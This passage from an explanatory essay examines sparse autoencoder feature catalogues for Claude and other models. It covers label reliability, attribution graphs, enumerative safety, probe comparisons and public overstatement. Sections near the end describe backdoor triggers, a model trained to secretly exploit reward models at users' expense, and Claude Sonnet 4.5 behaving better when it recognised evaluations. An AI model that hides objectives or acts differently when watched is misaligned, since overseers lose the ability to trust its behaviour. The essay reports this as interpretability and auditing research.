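The label fits 90 weak activations and 95 strong ones, or 18.5% of all activations. But the strong activations account for most of the activity, so the label fits about 62% of the activity. The label therefore describes the latent badly when measured by number of activations, but fairly well when measured by share of activity.

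The first measure matters a great deal for monitoring. The critic imagines a system that shuts down an AI whenever the code-error latent is active too often. That latent also responds weakly to many things other than code errors, so the system would raise frequent false alarms. Raising the threshold would remove many of these, but the system would then miss some real errors.

Templeton and colleagues were less concerned about weak activations because they did not expect them to be especially meaningful. They had found that setting small values to zero could make latents more specific without increasing reconstruction error much. They also noted that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

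Some labels don't seem to fit even the strongest examples. A latent labelled "Rwanda" appears to be inactive on the word "Rwanda" in the passages displayed for it, which made one reader doubt that it represents the country. The latent for California is most active on text that follows the word "California", not on the word itself, so both latents may represent something like "this passage is about that place". The one-word label doesn't distinguish the name from the topic, and someone who used the latent to detect the name would think it was broken.

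A single phrase can also activate several entries with overlapping labels. The bridge latent was the most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A reader cannot learn from the first latent's label what each of the five contributes to the model's computation.

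Labels are also an uncertain way to find the same feature in two catalogues. The critic took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed from the smallest SAE and found counterparts for only 7 in the largest. The latents for phishing attacks and betrayal between friends, for instance, had none. The larger SAE may lack the other 15, or it may have them under different descriptions, and comparing labels can't show which.

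### The evidence in favour of the labels

The best evidence for the labels comes from steering. For example, researchers steered the code-error latent in both directions, and both results matched its label. When they set it to three times its maximum, Claude responded to correct code with an error message. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault.

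As with the bridge, though, the researchers tested the latent only at exaggerated values. The critic accepted the bridge label at those values but disputed it for weaker activations.

The researchers also used the 0-to-3 scale on randomly chosen latents and on neurons from the preceding layer. The latents scored significantly better, so the good results were not limited to the four latents chosen because they were easy to interpret. But neurons are an easy baseline to beat, as in Anthropic's other comparisons, so this is only weak evidence that a typical label is correct.

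### The most active latents are often not the important ones

Even a correct label only describes when a latent is active, not how much it affects the model's output. On the earlier, somewhat cherry-picked question about the capital of Kobe Bryant's state, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect.

This may seem to contradict Templeton and colleagues' statement that the largest activations have the most impact. The two are compatible, because the statement concerns one latent at different strengths, and the result on this prompt concerns different latents. The researchers estimated a latent's effect on the answer with a quantity called attribution:

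$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's activity and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ measures how sensitive the model's preference for one answer over another is to small changes in each activation. A latent for punctuation might have an activity of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.01, which gives an attribution of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A latent for the Lakers with an activity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5 would have an attribution of 0.5.

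Attribution only approximates a latent's effect, but on this prompt it predicted that effect much better than activity did. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest effect.

A similar difference appeared with a simpler prompt, in which Claude had to complete a sentence about how John feels after he says that he wants to be alone. Of the two latents that contributed most to the answer "sad", one represented wanting to be alone and the other represented sadness. Apart from some that respond to the start of any text, the most active latents included one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

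A latent's importance also depends on the question. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers again had large effects. The latents for California and Los Angeles, which had mattered in the question about the state capital, now had little effect, although their labels were the same.

### From entries to a route

A list of influential latents does not show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, each of which traces the links between latents for a single prompt.

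The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what the model's neurons will compute from the activations instead of reconstructing the activations themselves. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones. The researchers then replace the neurons with these latents and measure the strength of each link:

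$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here, $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier latent $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the later latent $t$ on this prompt. The links into a latent add up to its input, and the latent becomes active if that input exceeds a threshold.

The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the researchers add "error nodes" that supply the difference. Suppose a latent that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from a latent for Texas, 0.5 from one for capitals and 0.3 from an error node. Then 15% of its total input of 2.0 is unexplained. Error nodes have links to later latents but no incoming links, so a route traced backward stops when it reaches one.

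Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, using 30 million latents across all its layers. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, latents for Dallas led to latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers tested the graph by suppressing the Texas latents in Claude itself and activating latents for California instead, Claude answered "Sacramento".

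A picture of nearby dots cannot provide this kind of evidence. But Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. In one example graph that Ameisen and colleagues give for a smaller model, routes from the words of the prompt carried 61% of the influence on the output, and error nodes were the source of the other 39%. The problem was much worse when someone used deliberately garbled text to ask Claude to write malware. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

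Attention is another reason, because the method copies from the original model which earlier tokens each token draws on and does not explain why. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B. The graph traced this answer to a latent that marks the text after "B", but did not show the step in which Claude recognised 1945 as the right year.

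The graphs give another reason to be careful with labels. Lindsey and colleagues found latents in late layers that become active just before the model produces a certain word and make that word less likely. Someone who looked only at when the one for "Austin" was active might label it "about to say Austin", although it makes "Austin" less likely.

### Reading a latent's role from the model's weights

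Researchers can also study what latents do without collecting passages. Liu and Deng combined each latent's direction with the weights that turn a model's final state into scores for the next token, to find the tokens the latent promotes. They counted a latent as having a clear token meaning if its top tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its influence was concentrated on a few tokens.

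On average across layers, about 24% of the SAE latents for Gemma 2 2B passed, and about 26% for Gemma 2 9B. The share was lowest in the middle layers. These figures depend heavily on the thresholds. The researchers set each criterion's threshold at its median in a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half the latents in that layer could have passed. A meaningful latent can also fail the test. For example, a latent for flattery could fail because flattery has no vocabulary of its own.

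Other latents affect which tokens the model takes information from. Liu and Deng combined the latents' directions with the weights of the next layer's attention heads to identify latents that should strongly influence which tokens attend to which. They then removed some of these and, for comparison, other latents active at the same position. Removing latents that direct a token's own attention typically had at least 43 times the effect of removing the comparison latents. For latents that attract attention from later tokens, the effect was 9 to 37 times as large. A label based on the topic of the activating passages would not describe this role.

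Both sets of removals used the passage on which each latent was most active. They confirm that the weights can show what a latent does at full strength, but they do not show what it does when weakly active, and most of the bridge latent's activations are weak.

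## What can be concluded from a catalogue known to be incomplete?

A researcher can study one latent's label and effects without knowing what else the catalogue contains. But the most ambitious plan for using catalogues, which interpretability researchers call enumerative safety, requires a complete one. A researcher would list every feature in a model and check that none of them could lead to dangerous behaviour.

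### A complete list as a guarantee

Huben and colleagues describe enumerative safety as an ambitious dream of their field. They define it as a guarantee that a model will not do things like deceive people, based on an explanation of the model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features. They credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work on superposition.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) argues that a complete set of features would give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", so they could reason about all of a model's behaviour by going through its parts. Machine learning researchers usually measure a model's average performance on a sample of inputs. But a claim such as "this model will never lie" covers every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the sample, and nobody can test them all. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought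 it would require a way to cope with the sheer number of features.

Even a complete catalogue of features would be only a first step toward showing that a model is not deceptive. A model can have a feature for deception without being deceptive, so researchers would have to show that no such feature feeds into the circuits that determine the model's responses to users.

The catalogue would also have to cover unusual situations. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when its input contains a secret phrase. An SAE trained on ordinary text would never receive the activations that the phrase produces, so nothing in its training would lead it to learn a latent for them.

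Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responded both to general discussions of security vulnerabilities and to actual vulnerable code. This gave them some hope that an SAE trained on abstract discussions of safety problems would also catch concrete cases outside its training data. That could work for dangers that people write about, but an arbitrary secret phrase would not appear in such discussions.

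### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a feature for detecting some secret trigger, and searches the catalogue for it. If she finds a latent for the trigger and confirms what it does, she knows that the feature exists, however many other features the catalogue lacks.

If she finds nothing, her conclusion depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Say she had a 60% chance of finding the feature if it exists. Out of 100 models like this one, 50 would have the feature, and she would find it in 30 of them and miss it in 20. She would also find nothing in the 50 models without it. So 20 of the 70 models in which she found nothing, or about 29%, would have the feature.

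With only a 10% chance of finding it, she would miss it in 45 of the 50 models. The feature would then exist in 45 of the 95 models where she found nothing, or about 47%. The search would have told her almost nothing. In general, if $p$ is the probability she started with and $d$ is the chance of finding a feature that exists,

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

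The 60% figure comes from the London borough test and is only an illustration here, because a feature that matters for safety might be much rarer than one for a borough.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher never thinks she has found a feature that isn't there. Given how unreliable labels can be, that is generous. The last column of this table shows what happens if she makes this mistake in 10% of the models without the feature:

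| Chance of finding the feature if it exists | Probability it exists if she finds nothing | If she finds it, with no false finds | If she finds it, with 10% false finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 29% | 100% | 86% |
| 99% | 1% | 100% | 91% |

In the first row, a false find is as likely as a true one, so even a find does not change the probability. Researchers can guard against false finds by testing the latent they have found, for example by steering with it, but they have no similar test for a latent they have not found.

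The chance of finding a feature also depends on the search. Templeton and colleagues could not read every entry, so they mostly gave Claude prompts about a concept and looked at the most active latents. These often represented punctuation or syntax. The researchers got better results by using several prompts at once and excluding latents that were also active on unrelated ones. Suppose the catalogue has a 60% chance of containing the feature if the model has it, and the search has an 80% chance of finding it if it is there. The overall chance of finding it is then 48%, and finding nothing leaves a probability of about 34% that the model has the feature, instead of 29%.

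Searching a second catalogue helps only if it has different gaps. If each catalogue has a 60% chance, independently of the other, of containing a feature the model has, finding the feature in neither lowers the probability that the model has it from 29% after the first search to about 14%. If both catalogues miss the same features because those features were too rare in the training text, the second search adds no information and the probability stays at 29%.

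A guarantee also has to cover many dangers at once. Suppose there are 20 possible dangerous features, each with an independent 5% chance of existing in a model. The chance that the model has at least one is then 64%. If a researcher searches for all 20, with a 60% chance of finding each one that exists, and finds none, the probability for each falls to about 2%, but there is still a 34% chance that the model has at least one. This calculation leaves out any dangerous features that nobody thought to list.

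### Latents against simple classifiers

An incomplete catalogue could still be useful in practice. In 2025, two groups tested whether latents help classify texts from a model's activations. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which takes little compute to train from labelled examples and doesn't need a catalogue.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a place in New York was in Manhattan. For each task, they ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those latents.

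They compared SAE classifiers with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and small neural networks. To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and uses the best one on new data, then tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the results. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered average performance on new data. This can happen if the added method sometimes scores best on validation data by luck.

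The researchers had expected latents to help more when the data were poor, because a few meaningful latents should leave less room for a classifier to learn the wrong thing. They tested this in three ways:

- They cut the number of training examples to as few as two.
- They varied the share of one class from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.

On average, the latents brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the new texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

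One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The classifier's eight main latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the latent that a language model rated most relevant, the classifier did a little better on the new texts. So some of the trouble came from latents that had matched the training examples by accident.

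*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods. Several times they got a promising result, but the advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a strong simple method to compare it with.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, chose a task closer to safety, which was to detect whether a user was asking a chat version of Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve more ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible.

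The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. Others contained harmful text inside a harmless request, such as a request to count its words. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless disguises that the classifiers had not seen in training.

The researchers scored each classifier by how often it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could even fit the training data well. A combination of about 20 latents did, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

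Smith and colleagues considered several explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly.
- The SAE may lack some of them altogether.
- The SAE may represent misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the relevant concepts.

Only the third involves gaps in the catalogue, and the researchers guessed that several of these causes contributed. One result does show that the SAE loses relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. It would put roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the original probe.

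The linear probe's success doesn't show that Gemma has a feature for harmful intent, either. Olah gives the example of an image model that detects snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and combines them into a dog's head in the next. A probe on the earlier layer could find a "dog detector" that the model doesn't have there. This would mislead someone trying to map the model, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to catch harmful requests.

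After these results, Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and moved to other topics, such as how a model changes during further training. They stressed that the decision rested on more than one negative result. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results with steering and with removing dangerous knowledge from models, and the few clear successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not think SAEs were useless.

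They also questioned whether complete catalogues were the right goal. They argued that a decent approximation of what the model computes might be enough to debug a strange failure or detect a deceptive model. That makes the negative results for SAEs more worrying, because simpler methods did better even on tasks that did not require a complete catalogue.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The same project produced one clear success. Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have done well by detecting questions rather than harm.

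The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before running their comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probe, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the SAE. The researchers doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found faults in datasets this way. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single latent was about as accurate as the official labels, because many of the labels were wrong. But they could get similar results without an SAE by looking for the texts on which an ordinary probe was most active.

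The aim of an auditing exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025 was also to find something unexpected. The organisers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model tried to do this by exploiting their supposed biases, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective.

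Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's internals and its training data, and SAEs were among the tools they used. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. This shows that a catalogue can contribute to a realistic investigation, but not how much it contributed here, because the successful teams could also search the training data by meaning, which turned out to be a good alternative to using an SAE.

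Anthropic has since used SAE latents to assess new models before release, including in 2026. In the September 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers looked for latents that had become more active on safety tests over the course of training, and found that some represented fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed such latents, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests as artificial.

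The researchers could make this discovery with an incomplete catalogue, but if they had found no such latents, they could not have concluded that Claude was unaware of being tested.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that the good and bad results for SAEs are consistent, because SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests already knows the concept and can collect examples of it, and a probe trained on those examples will usually do better than a latent that happens to be close to the concept. But training a probe isn't an option for someone who doesn't yet know what distinguishes two sets of texts, whereas a catalogue offers thousands of labelled candidates.

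Templeton and colleagues had made a similar argument. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but finding a latent afterwards usually takes only one or a few prompts, while a probe needs new examples for every concept. They also would not have thought to train a probe for inner conflict before seeing a latent for it activate in the forgetting test.

This distinction explains most of the results well. It is also compatible with an incomplete catalogue, because a discovery remains valid however many others the catalogue missed. But in the examples above, researchers could often have made the same discovery by simpler means, so the main advantage of SAEs may be convenience.

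Some tasks fall between the two categories. Kantamneni and colleagues mention work in which researchers used latents to remove gender bias from a classifier. The classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, and it had learned to rely on gender because gender and profession were correlated in its training data. The researchers knew which concept they wanted to remove, but they couldn't train a probe for it because they had no examples that separated gender from profession. Instead, they went through the latents that the classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. They were acting on a known concept, and a catalogue suits this task well in principle, but deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

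### Which uses need a complete catalogue?

How much the gaps matter depends on what researchers want to conclude:

| Use | Does it need a complete catalogue? |
|---|---|
| Prove that a model can't behave in some dangerous way | Yes, along with the circuits that connect the features |
| Guarantee that suppressing certain latents will stop a model from giving advice on weapons | Yes, because the model could rely on a missing feature or on the part of its activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct |
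| Watch for a known danger | No, but the latent must have few exceptions, and a linear probe may do better |
| Steer a model with one latent | No |
| Find faults in a dataset | No, though some faults may stay hidden |
| Look for a hidden objective | No if researchers find one, yes if they want to conclude from the catalogue that there is none |
| Compare a model before and after further training | No for noticing a change, yes for concluding that nothing else has changed |

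Where the answer is yes, researchers could settle for a probability instead of a guarantee. They would need to know how often their search succeeds, which they can measure without a complete catalogue by planting hidden objectives in many models and counting how many auditors find. If auditors found 19 out of 20, then failing to find one in a new model would lower the probability that it has one from, say, 50% to about 5%. The auditing exercise was a first step, but it had only one model and four teams. The planted objectives would also have to be about as hard to find as the ones that arise by accident, and nobody yet knows how hard those are.

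## Did the public account of the map match the evidence?

Anyone who searches a feature catalogue and finds nothing needs to know how incomplete the catalogue is to interpret that result. People who only hear that researchers have mapped a model's mind also need to know how incomplete the map is. Most of them learned of the Claude 3 Sonnet result from Anthropic's publicity or the news rather than the long technical paper, and some of the paper's reservations didn't reach them.

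### From the paper to the information sheet

Even readers of the paper's first page would not have learned how much was missing. Templeton and colleagues begin with six key results, none of which gives the share of Claude's features they had found. One result is that a concept's frequency seems to determine how large a dictionary must be to include it, which at least implies that rare concepts are absent. They also warn near the start that the research is very preliminary and that readers should not make too much of the mere existence of latents for lying or bioweapons. They don't say until much later, among the limitations, that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features.

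Anthropic kept the most important reservation in its announcement, saying near the end that the latents it found represent a "small subset" of the concepts the model learned. It also kept a version of the warning about dangerous latents, explaining that a latent for flattery means Claude could flatter users, not that it will. But the announcement also contains speculation that none of the experiments tested. Anthropic suggested that the closeness of related latents might be the origin of Claude's "excellent ability to make analogies and metaphors", but the fact that two latents have similar directions does not show that Claude uses the similarity to make an analogy. Anthropic also wrote that it might be possible to remove dangerous subject matter from a model entirely, which an incomplete catalogue can't guarantee.

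The undated information sheet for businesses leaves out more of the limitations. Anthropic begins it by admitting that nobody understands how large language models work, and says that its method reveals what they are "thinking" only to a limited degree. But Anthropic does not mention that the features come from one layer, or that they are a small part of the total. It still offers companies in regulated industries such as finance the prospect of an "audit trail" for how a model produced a particular output.

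An audit trail needs more than a list of concepts, as Anthropic had acknowledged in its announcement. The attribution graphs of 2025 come closer to an audit trail, but they gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, so a bank that had to justify a loan decision could not rely on them. The sheet describes future possibilities, so it is not false, but a business reader could not have known how distant those possibilities were.

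Anthropic also wrote a policy memo with the same title as the announcement, so the phrase "mapping the mind" went to policymakers as well as customers.

### What the press passed on

Roose (2024), in *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, covered the result for the New York Times, and at least two Indian newspapers reprinted his article. The longer reprint, in Deccan Herald, includes Olah's caution that interpretability was far from solved and his guess that there were billions of features, compared with the 10 million or so found. Roose also explains there that even a full set would not be enough to understand everything a model does.

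All of this comes in the last few paragraphs. Business Standard printed a shorter version that stops before them, and added a summary box that repeats the findings without mentioning any limits. It also changed a sentence about other researchers finding similar things in "small- and medium-size language models" to refer to "these language models", as if other groups had already studied models like Claude in the same way.

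Both versions are also slightly wrong about the method. The researchers trained the SAEs on ordinary text, without a list of topics, but Roose wrote that they looked for patterns that appeared when they prompted Claude to talk about certain topics. The difference affects how a reader pictures the gaps, because if the researchers had gone through topics one by one, a missing London borough would just be one they had not reached yet.

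The technology news site VentureBeat joked about mind control but was fairly clear about the limits. It reported that the features came from the middle layer, and that Anthropic had identified millions of them, compared with billions in the largest models. Those figures refer to different models, since Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model, and nobody had measured the billions. VentureBeat also wrote that the researchers had uncovered "pathways in the model's brain", but a catalogue of one layer does not contain pathways.

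Data Privacy and Security Insider, a publication for lawyers, compared the method to a CAT scan. The comparison suits the single layer, which is a bit like one slice through a body. But a scan shows every large organ in the slice, even those rarely needed, while an SAE tends to miss whatever was rare in its training text. The article acknowledged that much work remained to map such models fully, but didn't indicate how much.

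It also suggested that the research might lead to regulation of individual features and give new arguments to people who sue AI developers. The missing fraction would matter in both cases. A rule that required a company to suppress its model's bioweapons latent would not cover any knowledge of bioweapons outside that latent, and a court that heard about the latent might wrongly assume that the company could find everything else the model knew.

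The table compares what readers of each account could learn about three of the main limits:

| Account | Most features missing? | Only one layer? | Features alone don't explain how the model works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper by Templeton and colleagues | Yes, probably by orders of magnitude | Yes | Yes |
| Announcement by Anthropic | Yes, near the end | Yes | Yes |
| Information sheet by Anthropic | No | No | No |
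| New York Times article in Deccan Herald | Yes, about 10 million found, billions likely | No | Yes |
| Shorter reprint of the article by Roose | No | No | No |
| VentureBeat | Yes, millions compared with billions | Yes | No |
| Data Privacy and Security Insider | Only that much work remains | No | No |

The press coverage was not consistently worse than Anthropic's own account. Two of the four news accounts gave readers a rough idea of what fraction of the features had been found, which Anthropic's own sheet did not.

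### Did Anthropic oversell the result?

On the day the paper came out, an AI safety researcher published a review that praised the experiments but accused Anthropic of overselling them. Sixteen days earlier, the reviewer had listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might achieve and given each a probability. The reviewer judged that the paper achieved three of them.

The review also gives the paper a score. An achievement with probability $p$ earns $1-p$ points, and a failure costs $p$ points. The total is therefore the number of achievements minus the sum of all ten probabilities. The paper scored −0.74, so the probabilities must have added up to 3.74:

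$$3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

The reviewer had expected between three and four achievements and counted three. This small shortfall is weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. The more serious complaint is about which achievements were missing. One was finding and removing a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could.

The reviewer argued that Anthropic had mostly presented hand-picked examples, which are useful to science but don't show that SAEs help engineers find and fix faults. In the steering experiments, too, the researchers chose which changes to make after seeing which latents they had. A fairer test would set the list of changes in advance, then compare SAEs with other ways of making them. The paper does compare SAEs with another steering method, but only in seven cases where a latent had already worked. In the 2025 classification tests by Kantamneni, Smith and their colleagues,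 simpler methods generally did at least as well as SAEs, which supports the reviewer's concern.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a demonstration that comes closer to such a test because it began with a known fault. Llama 3.1 8B answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had used another model to describe what made each of Llama's neurons active. Some of the neurons most active on the question had descriptions involving dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, Llama answered correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he applauded, and adds that the same repair would be trivial in a five-line program. He also points out that knowing something about millions of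 neurons is different from knowing everything about one.

The reviewer also objected to general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", the first of the paper's key results. The paper shows well that some latents in a large model are interpretable, but the statement can also be read as saying that SAEs make large models interpretable, which the paper does not show. Templeton and colleagues drew this distinction when they introduced their four simplest examples, which they said were meant only to show that interpretable features exist, but they left it out of the list of key results.

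### The investor who said the problem was solved

According to the reviewer, this kind of publicity had consequences outside research. The reviewer cited a statement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz about the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can follow how an AI model reaches its conclusions. The firm claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and gave this as a reason to trust open-source models.

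*If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the firm made the claim to the US President in 2023 and later repeated it to the UK Parliament. The second statement was evidence for a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. The committee published its report on 2 February 2024, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Generative AI*. The claim therefore predates Anthropic's map by more than three months and cannot be based on it.

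Anthropic's publicity for its one-layer model in October 2023 might still have contributed. But the firm did not name the advancements it meant, and nobody has shown that it meant this result. A result from such a small model would not have supported the claim anyway.

Specialists rejected the statement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, one of more than a dozen signatories, called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it. *If Anyone Builds It*, which argues that the dangers of AI are grave, reports no known case of anyone involved correcting the record with either government.

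Several people defended Anthropic against the review, saying that the investor had made the mistake and that Anthropic's researchers had been open about how much they still didn't know. One pointed out that Olah had told the New York Times that many challenges lay ahead. But in the same sentence, Olah said the challenge that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock, and an optimist could easily remember only that half. Other defenders said it was important to learn whether the method works on large models, which few groups outside the companies can test, and that striking results bring people into the field.

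The reviewer accepted most of this, but replied that if officials come to believe interpretability is solved, someone should ask where that belief came from. Researchers could choose words that people with an interest in the outcome would find hard to misuse. The reviewer conceded that this takes effort and might not be worth it.

The defenders have the better case on the Andreessen Horowitz statement, because the claim was older than the paper and its link to Anthropic's earlier publicity is a guess. But the newspaper reprints support the reviewer's advice. An editor shortened an article by cutting its last paragraphs, which contained the only passage about the missing features, so the passage was lost without any misuse. Anthropic had put its own reservation in a similar place, and moving one sentence to the top of an announcement takes very little effort.

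### OpenAI's announcement two weeks later

On 6 June 2024, OpenAI announced similar work on GPT-4 in more cautious language. The announcement's second sentence describes features as patterns "that we hope are human interpretable", and its subtitle calls the 16 million extracted features "oft-interpretable". Under "Limitations", the researchers wrote that many features became active with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to their apparent meaning, and that they had no good way to check their interpretations. They also wrote that finding features at one point in a model is only one step towards interpreting it.

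In the same section, OpenAI says that SAEs "may need" billions or trillions of features to fully map a leading model. OpenAI could not narrow the total to within a factor of a thousand. 16 million features would be at most 1.6% of the total if it is 1 billion, and at most 0.0016% if it is 1 trillion.

OpenAI's wording had one of the same problems as Anthropic's. The company wrote that it had found 16 million features, but that is the number of latents in its SAE, and its researchers could not interpret many of them.

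### How the companies have described such work since

By 2025 Anthropic was more direct about how little it understood. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which announced its work on attribution graphs, states in its first paragraph that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The earlier announcement had left its main reservation until the end.

The comparisons remained ambitious. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues likened their method to the way neuroscientists produce a "wiring diagram" of the brain. A wiring diagram of a machine normally shows all its connections, whereas an attribution graph shows some of those that mattered for one prompt. They also reported how often the method worked, which helps readers judge the comparison. But that success rate measures the share of prompts the researchers could make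 sense of, not the share of the model's features they had found.

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gave the count of over 30 million features but also wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes that line and argues that such talk of black boxes is part of the AI industry's myth-making. It argues that the term describes a difficulty with statistics and has no bearing on whether a model reasons about ethics. Anthropic has therefore been criticised both for making its models sound better understood than they are and for making them sound more mysterious than they are.

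In 2026, Anthropic wrote on its interpretability page that its early work "focused on mapping the internal mechanisms of AI models", and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand how they think. This wording could give the impression that the mapping is finished. It is also rather generous if the early work includes the 2024 catalogue, which listed what one layer represents and left the mechanisms for later.

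The newer projects on that page do not produce the same kind of catalogue. In one, researchers train Claude to translate its activations into readable text. In another, from July 2026, Anthropic reports a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output. Neither project's short description gives a figure for how much of the model's activity the method captures. For the first, readers could still ask how well the original activations can be rebuilt from the text, although a count of entries would make little sense for a method that produces sentences.

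Journalists have kept using the map metaphor. The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* calls interpretability researchers "new cartographers" who "have begun to map this terrain". "Begun" is fair, and the article's full title adds that Anthropic doesn't know what Claude is either.

Critics who think the public hears too much optimism also have no measurement of how much of a model anyone understands. If Anyone Builds It guesses that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be. It also says that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that engineers had of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, but adds that the thousandth is "not a calculated figure". Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number inside it, so the comparison is a useful reminder of what full understanding would look like.

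### The figures that belong beside a claim

Researchers can report several quantities that do say something about coverage. For Claude 3 Sonnet, most were already in the paper:

| What a reader would need to know | Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Where the researchers looked | The residual stream of one layer, while Claude processed text |
| How many latents were alive | About 11.7 million of 33,554,432 in the largest SAE |
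| How much of the activations the SAE reproduced | At least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token |
| How many known concepts had an entry | About 60% of London boroughs |
| How common a concept had to be for an even chance of an entry | About once in 12 million tokens |
| How many latents matched a recognisable concept | Unknown, though random latents were easier to interpret than neurons |
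| How many features there were in total | Unknown |

A further useful figure is how much worse the model performs when it has to work from the reconstruction, which OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

No single row is enough to show how complete a catalogue is, since splitting inflates the number of live latents and leaving out rare concepts hardly changes the variance explained. The borough test is the easiest to understand, but it covers only 32 places in one city. Companies would do better to choose several lists of concepts in advance, including some lists of rare ones, and publish the results for all of them.

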